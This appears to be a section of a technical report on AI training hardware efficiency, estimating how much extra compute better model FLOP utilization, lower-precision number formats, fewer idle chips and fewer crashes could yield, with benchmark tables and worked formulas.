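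There is even less public evidence about reinforcement learning in FP4. The experiments in this section all concern pretraining, in which a model learns to predict existing text. In reinforcement learning, rounding errors could affect both the model's attempts at a task and the updates based on them. Developers have begun to try FP4 for reinforcement learning. In a July 2026 post about doing this in NVFP4, cited by Kim and colleagues, Ziang Li and the company humans& recommend keeping the first and last blocks in higher precision. There is still no controlled comparison at the scale of Nvidia's pretraining run, so the 1.1 to 1.3x gain applies only to pretraining.

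## How much more work could be had from existing chips through higher utilization?

A well-managed training run uses about 40% of its chips' peak 16-bit speed for the arithmetic the model requires. The practical ceiling seems to be about 60%, so better software could get up to 1.5 times as much training from the same chips. A 1.5x gain equals 1.3 years of growth at 1.37x a year. Developers with the best-tuned software have already achieved most of this gain, while those with badly run fleets could more than double their output. Larger clusters and faster chips tend to lower utilization.

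### Three separate losses

A company can lose computing time because some of its chips have no work, because a training run has crashed and is restarting, or because running chips spend much of their time on something other than the model's arithmetic. These losses multiply:

useful share of peak = share of chips with work × share of time training × MFU

Model FLOP utilization (MFU) is the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that a training run uses for operations the model requires. Suppose a company has work for 85% of its chips, its runs make progress 90% of the time, and MFU is 40%. It then gets 31% of the arithmetic its chips could do. Raising the three shares to 95%, 95% and 60% would give 54%, or 1.8 times as much, mostly because of the higher MFU.

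Published MFU figures often cover only a few minutes of uninterrupted training, so they leave out time lost to crashes. Others are calculated over the whole job's elapsed time, which includes those losses.

### Calculating MFU

For a given number format,

MFU = FLOP per token × tokens per second per chip / peak FLOP per second

In a benchmark from *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025), 128 H100s train a 175-billion-parameter model, the size of GPT-3, in FP8. At $1.42 per chip-hour, training on a million tokens costs $0.542, so each chip processes 2.62 million tokens an hour, or 728 a second. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.05 × 10^12 FLOP per token for this model. Each chip therefore does about 764 trillion useful FLOP per second, or 39% of its FP8 peak of 1,979 trillion. This is slightly lower than the 39.5% Patel and Nishball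 report because the 6-FLOP rule leaves out the arithmetic in attention.

The same run would have an MFU of 77% if measured against the H100's 16-bit peak, so an MFU figure means little without the number format of the peak used to calculate it. In BF16, the benchmark reached an MFU of 54%, or 534 trillion useful FLOP per second. If a developer switched to FP8, its MFU would fall from 54% to 39.5%, but training would be almost 1.5 times as fast.

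Many runs mix number formats, which have different peak speeds. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) combines the peaks according to how long each part of the work would take at full speed. If half the operations on a GB200 use BF16, with a peak of 2,500 trillion operations per second, and half use FP8, with a peak of 5,000 trillion, the combined peak is 3,333 trillion.

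Hardware utilization counts every operation the chip performs, including repeated ones. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chip does 8 FLOP per parameter instead of 6, so an MFU of 30% corresponds to a hardware utilization of 40%. For PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, Google reported an MFU of 46.2% and a hardware utilization of 57.8%.

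The "GPU busy" reading in ordinary monitoring tools is much less informative, because it measures only the share of time in which at least one program is running on the chip. A chip waiting for data from another chip can show 100% even though its arithmetic circuits are idle.

Developers can also miscalculate MFU. Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, found a job on 288 chips with a reported MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips showed 26%. The training software had calculated MFU as if part of the model worked on 2,048 numbers per token, when it worked on only 512. The corrected MFU was 18%.

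### Where the time goes

According to Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), matrix multiplications take about 70% of the running time for Llama 3 405B, a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token. They take under 50% for DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small subnetworks, or experts.

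Much of the difference comes from communication between chips. The experts sit on different chips, so every mixture-of-experts layer has to send tokens to other chips and collect the results. Without optimization, this can take up to 60% of training time. The hardware also matters a lot. Nvidia spread DeepSeek-V3's experts over groups of 64 chips. A GB200 rack connects 72 chips with fast links, so the whole group fits in one rack. H100 servers link only eight chips this way, so the traffic has to cross a slower network, where it would take nearly half of each training step with standard software.

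Software can hide some of the communication between chips by doing arithmetic at the same time, but the two compete for the chip's resources. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, tested one such method on four B300 chips. Communication took 15% of the time, so hiding all of it without slowing the arithmetic would have raised speed by up to 17%. The actual gain was 1%, because when the two overlapped, communication took twice as long and the multiplications took 20% longer.

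Pipelines cause another loss. When a model is too large for one group of chips, developers give each group a stage of successive layers and pass small batches of data from stage to stage. The last stage has nothing to do at the start of a step, and the first has nothing to do between its forward and backward work. With p stages and m small batches,

idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

With 32 batches, chips sit idle 18% of the time in an eight-stage pipeline and 9% of the time in a four-stage one. Nvidia used eight stages for DeepSeek-V3 on H100s but four on GB200s, which have more than twice the memory.

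Memory limits also force chips to repeat work. DeepSeek-V3's intermediate results can exceed 130 GB per chip in BF16, but an H100 has only 80 GB of memory. When Tao and colleagues had their software recalculate these results instead of storing them, peak memory fell by a quarter but training slowed by 21%. Moving the results to the server's main memory was impractical because it would have required 384 GB per second over a link that carries 63 GB per second.

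Experts also receive uneven numbers of tokens, so some chips finish early and wait. Tao and colleagues measured the slowdown by comparing a trained router, which chooses the experts, with random choices that spread tokens evenly. The trained router was about 1% slower in a small model whose experts all fit on each chip, and about 9% slower in a larger one with experts spread over eight chips. Benchmarks often route tokens randomly or force an even split, so real runs may be somewhat slower than the published figures.

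The fastest chips can be delayed because the server's CPU can't issue instructions quickly enough. Nvidia found that this was the main limit on speed for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB200. Recording a sequence of instructions once and replaying it raised speed by about 10%, but used 7 GB of extra memory.

| Cause of lost time | Remedies | What the remedies cost |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Keep groups of experts within fast links; overlap transfers with arithmetic | Expensive racks; slower arithmetic during transfers |
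| Pipeline gaps | Fewer stages; more batches per step | More memory per chip; smaller, less efficient multiplications |
| Limited memory | Recalculate results; store them in 8 bits | Repeated arithmetic; rounding errors |
| Uneven expert loads | Reward even routing; limit tokens per expert | Less freedom for the router; some dropped tokens |
| Small operations and slow instructions | Combine operations; record and replay them | Extra memory; less flexible software |
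| Checkpoints and crashes | Save in the background; keep spare chips ready | Storage and network traffic; idle spares |

Many of these remedies use up resources, such as memory, that other remedies need. Nvidia could overlap communication with computation on the H100 only because FP8 had freed enough memory for the extra buffers.

### How high has utilization been?

Utilization in frontier training runs has not clearly risen over time. PaLM reached 46% in 2022. In 2024, Meta reached 41% in the main training of Llama 3 405B and 38% in a later stage with longer texts.

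On a given chip, though, software can raise utilization a lot. Patel and Nishball found that updates to Nvidia's software during 2024 raised MFU in the GPT-3 benchmark from 34% to 54% in BF16 and from 29.5% to 39.5% in FP8. The gains then slowed. Training of the small model Llama 3 8B became only slightly faster between November 2024 and April 2025, almost two years after the H100 entered mass production.

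Blackwell chips have gone through a similar cycle. In July 2026, NVIDIA announced a record of 1,648 trillion FLOP per second per chip for DeepSeek-V3 on the GB300. Software accounted for a 1.5x gain in six months. NVIDIA called the result roughly three times the GB200's speed, but compared it with an old GB200 figure of 606 trillion. The GB200 had reached 1,048 trillion by March, so the GB300 result is only about 1.6x as fast.

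The table gives useful speed in trillions of FLOP per second per chip. For FP8 runs, it shows MFU against both peaks.

| Run | Format | Useful speed | MFU, 16-bit peak | MFU, 8-bit peak | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM, TPU v4, 2022 | BF16 | – | 46% | – | Google |
| Llama 3 405B, 16,000 H100s, 2024 | BF16 | 405 | 41% | – | Patel and Nishball |
| Llama 3 405B benchmark, 2,304 H100s | BF16 | 534 | 54% | – | Patel and Nishball |
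| Llama 3 405B benchmark, 2,304 H100s | FP8 | 851 | 86% | 43% | Patel and Nishball |
| DeepSeek-V3, 1,024 H100s | FP8 | 368 | 37% | 19% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB200s | FP8 | 1,048 | 42% | 21% | *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* |
| DeepSeek-V3, 256 GB300s | Not stated | 1,648 | 66% | 33% | NVIDIA |
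| 12.9-billion-parameter mixture of experts, 16 B300s | BF16 | 903 | 40% | – | Tao and colleagues |
| 1.2-trillion-parameter mixture of experts, 512 B300s | FP8 | 858 | 38% | 19% | Tao and colleagues |

On the H100 in FP8, the dense Llama model does more than twice as much useful arithmetic per second as DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model. But mixture-of-experts models can reach the same quality as dense ones with far less arithmetic, so a developer can save money by using one despite its lower MFU.

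FP4 lowers MFU again. With NVIDIA's 1.4x speedup on the GB200 and a doubled peak, an FP8 MFU of 40% would become 28%. Pedersen and colleagues report that the developers of a pretraining run on 6,144 GB200s sometimes switched from a mixture of NVFP4, FP8 and BF16 to BF16 alone while debugging, and that useful speed stayed about the same. Those periods may have been unusual, but the result suggests that something other than arithmetic limited the run. If so, the developers would have to fix that before they could benefit from FP4.

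### The practical ceiling

Even a program that only multiplies matrices can't reach an MFU of 100%. The H100's 16-bit peak is based on its arithmetic circuits running at 1,830 MHz. During a long series of large multiplications, Pedersen and colleagues measured an average of 1,352 MHz, because the chip slows down to stay within its power and temperature limits. That speed allows 74% of the peak, in line with the 70 to 80% that SemiAnalysis gives for Blackwell.

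If multiplications take 70% of the time and run at 74% of peak, MFU is 52%, close to the best H100 benchmarks. At that same speed, MFU would reach 60% only if multiplications took 81% of the time. An MFU of 70% would require 95%, which leaves almost no time for attention's other steps, communication or updating the weights.

Lambda's *Reproducible MFU optimization techniques* reports more than 60% utilization for Llama 3.1 on Blackwell chips, compared with an industry norm of 35 to 45%. Lambda rents out such chips, so it has a reason to present a large gain, and its 40% baseline is simply the middle of the industry range (Lambda, 2025). Still, 60% is consistent with what the clock speeds allow.

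| Change in MFU, same format | Gain | Growth at 1.37x a year |
|---|---|---|
| 54% to 60% | 1.1x | 4 months |
| 40% to 54% | 1.35x | 1.0 year |
| 40% to 60% | 1.5x | 1.3 years |
| 20% to 40% | 2x | 2.2 years |
| 40% to 100% (absolute bound) | 2.5x | 2.9 years |

At Epoch AI's estimate of 1.1x yearly growth in utilization, going from 40% to 60% would take a little over four years.

The 60% MFU ceiling applies to BF16. FP8 doubles a chip's peak throughput but speeds up training by only 1.3x to 1.5x, so the equivalent ceiling is 39 to 45%. The H100 benchmark for Llama 3 405B, at 43%, is already in that range. A developer that moved from 40% in BF16 to 42% in FP8 would get 2.1x as much work from the same chips (1.4x from the format times 1.5x from utilization), although its MFU would rise by only two percentage points.

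Mixture-of-experts models probably have more room to improve. If multiplications take half the training time, the same calculation gives an MFU of 37%. Raising that share to 70% would make training 1.4 times as fast, and Nvidia's recent progress on DeepSeek-V3 shows that gains of this size are possible. Developers using other software may have even more to gain. Over six months, Nvidia made DeepSeek-V3 training nearly 10 times as fast in JAX, a programming framework that began at Google, but training was still 38% slower than the record set with Nvidia's own framework.

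Flat budgets would strengthen the incentive to do this work. At $1.42 per chip-hour, 100,000 H100s cost about $1.2 billion a year, so a 1% improvement is worth about $12 million a year, enough to pay for a sizable team of engineers.

### Idle fleets and interrupted runs

Ordinary workloads use chips less efficiently than benchmarks do. In a two-week review of large internal clusters at Nvidia, Pedersen and colleagues found an average training MFU of about 20%, compared with the 35 to 50% they consider healthy. The average is uncertain because MFU data covered only about a fifth of the workloads.

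The more detailed sample covers 608 training jobs on H100s, with an average MFU of 25%. Job size alone doesn't explain the low average, since jobs on 768 chips averaged 17% while jobs on 1,024 chips averaged 35%. Some of the waste was easy to remove once noticed. A team training a model for robots had left a debugging option on, and turning it off raised utilization 2.5-fold.

The Information's *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once* reports that an internal memo put xAI's model FLOPs utilization (MFU) at about 11% in spring 2026, when the company had around 500,000 Nvidia chips. A researcher at a rival called this extremely low but said that most of xAI's competitors had trouble getting above 40%. If xAI could reach 40% on the same work, it would get 3.6 times as much from its chips. The comparison may be unfair, since the 11% could include experiments or waiting time that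 the rivals' figures leave out.

No large developer publishes the share of its chips that are completely idle. The Information describes training as "bursty" because researchers stop to study the results of one experiment before they start the next. xAI handed over Colossus 1, a cluster with more than 220,000 chips, to Anthropic. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed architecture design* suggests the cluster may have had more capacity than users of xAI's Grok needed. Such a deal puts idle chips to use, but Anthropic gets more compute per dollar only if it pays less than it would elsewhere.

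The possible gain from using idle chips depends on how many are idle. If a tenth of a fleet is idle, using the whole fleet gives 1.11 times as much work. Cloud companies had few idle chips in 2026, but a rented chip can still run at a model FLOP utilization (MFU) of 20%, which means the model's calculations use a fifth of the chip's peak computing speed.

Crashes have a similarly limited effect in a well-managed run. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 405B, or one every 2.8 hours, yet it spent more than 90% of the time training. Eliminating every interruption would have let it do at most 1.1x as much training in the same period.

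Checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model and its training state, keep the loss this small. After a crash, the run repeats everything since the last checkpoint, which on average is half the interval between them. Saving more often reduces the repeated work but takes time itself. The best interval is approximately

√(2 × time to save × time between crashes)

If each save stops training for 10 seconds and a crash occurs every 2.8 hours, the best interval between saves is about seven and a half minutes. Saving and redoing lost work then take about 4.5% of the time, not counting the time spent on restarts.

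New hardware can be much less reliable. In August 2025, Patel and Nishball wrote that nobody had yet completed a large training run on GB200 racks, partly because of faults in the copper connections between chips. Less than a year later, Pedersen and colleagues had data from 711 hours of training on 6,144 GB200s.

### Do gains in serving carry over to training?

Software has produced much larger gains for models that answer users' requests. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026) compares three software setups for running DeepSeek R1 on the same B300 chips, with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

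| Software | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|
| Without the three optimizations | About 1,000 |
| Experts spread over many chips; separate chips for reading prompts and writing answers | About 8,000 |
| The same, with several tokens predicted at once | About 14,000 |

The gain is this large because, in a simple setup, the chip's arithmetic circuits are mostly idle while it rereads the model's weights for each new token. *LatentMoE* (2026) lists the GB200's peak FP4 speed as 10,000 trillion operations per second and its memory bandwidth as 8 trillion bytes per second, so the chip can do 1,250 operations for every byte it reads. An FP4 weight takes half a byte and needs only two operations per token. The chip therefore has to process about 310 tokens each time it reads the weights to keep its arithmetic circuits busy.

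DeepSeek R1 sends each token to 8 of 256 experts, so about 10,000 tokens must be in progress for each expert to receive about 310 on average. One server can rarely handle that many requests at once. Spreading the experts over many chips lets far more requests share them.

Training doesn't have this problem, because the model processes thousands of tokens from each text at once. DeepSeek R1 needs about 74 billion FLOP to process a token. If the published speeds count prompt tokens as well as output, the simple setup uses under 2% of the B300's 8-bit peak, and the best one uses about 23%. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design, reaches about 20% or more of that peak in training. Most of the 14x gain therefore brings serving up to the level training has already reached. Faster communication between experts can help both training and serving, but there is no reason to expect a gain close to 14x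 in pretraining.

Reinforcement learning can benefit more, because generating the model's attempts at tasks is inference. If generation takes 70% of the time (an illustrative share), doubling its speed makes the whole process 1.5 times as fast, and making it eight times as fast makes the whole process 2.6 times as fast. Developers that already generate attempts with good serving software have achieved much of this gain.

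Reinforcement learning wastes chip capacity in additional ways. According to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core*, the average length within a batch of attempts is often a quarter to a half of the longest. If the chips wait for the longest attempt before starting the next batch, half or more of their capacity can go unused. Developers can avoid some of this waste by packing short attempts together. Many systems also use the same chips to generate attempts and to train on them, so they have to move one program's data out of memory before the other can start, and copy the updated weights across after every step. An MFU target of 60% makes little sense for generating attempts, because memory bandwidth is usually the limit at that stage.

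### Reasons utilization may fall

Larger clusters crash more often. With equally reliable chips, a cluster ten times the size of Meta's would stop about every 17 minutes. Restarts would have to be ten times as fast to take up the same share of time.

Larger clusters can also leave pipelines idle for more of the time. Beyond a certain point, adding tokens to each training step brings little benefit, so a developer can't keep enlarging the batch to occupy more chips. If it uses four times as many chips with the same batch, an eight-stage pipeline that had 32 small batches per step gets only eight, and its idle share rises from 18% to 47%. While the batch can still grow, adding chips slows each one very little. In NVIDIA's tests on DeepSeek-V3, going from 256 to 1,024 GB300s reduced the speed per chip by only 1.5%. A spending plateau would help limit idle time because clusters would grow more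 slowly.

Faster chips are harder to keep busy because memory bandwidth hasn't kept up with arithmetic speed. In Del Sozzo and colleagues' figures, the ratio of 16-bit speed to memory bandwidth doubles about every 2.4 years. The GB300 has 1.5 times the GB200's FP4 speed but the same memory bandwidth, so to stay busy it must process about 470 tokens each time it reads the weights, up from 310. Better links between chips can compensate, as they did for DeepSeek-V3, whose FP8 MFU was slightly higher on the GB200 than on the H100. But if MFU fell by 3% a year, annual growth of 1.37x in peak speed per dollar would give only 1.33x in useful compute per dollar.

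Developers may also leave chips idle on purpose. User demand varies during the day, and a company needs enough chips to serve the busiest hours. It can use some of the quiet hours for experiments or reinforcement learning, but it can't easily take thousands of chips from a large pretraining run whenever demand rises. A developer that raised its MFU from 40% to 48% but kept 15% of its chips free for peak demand would do about as much training as before.
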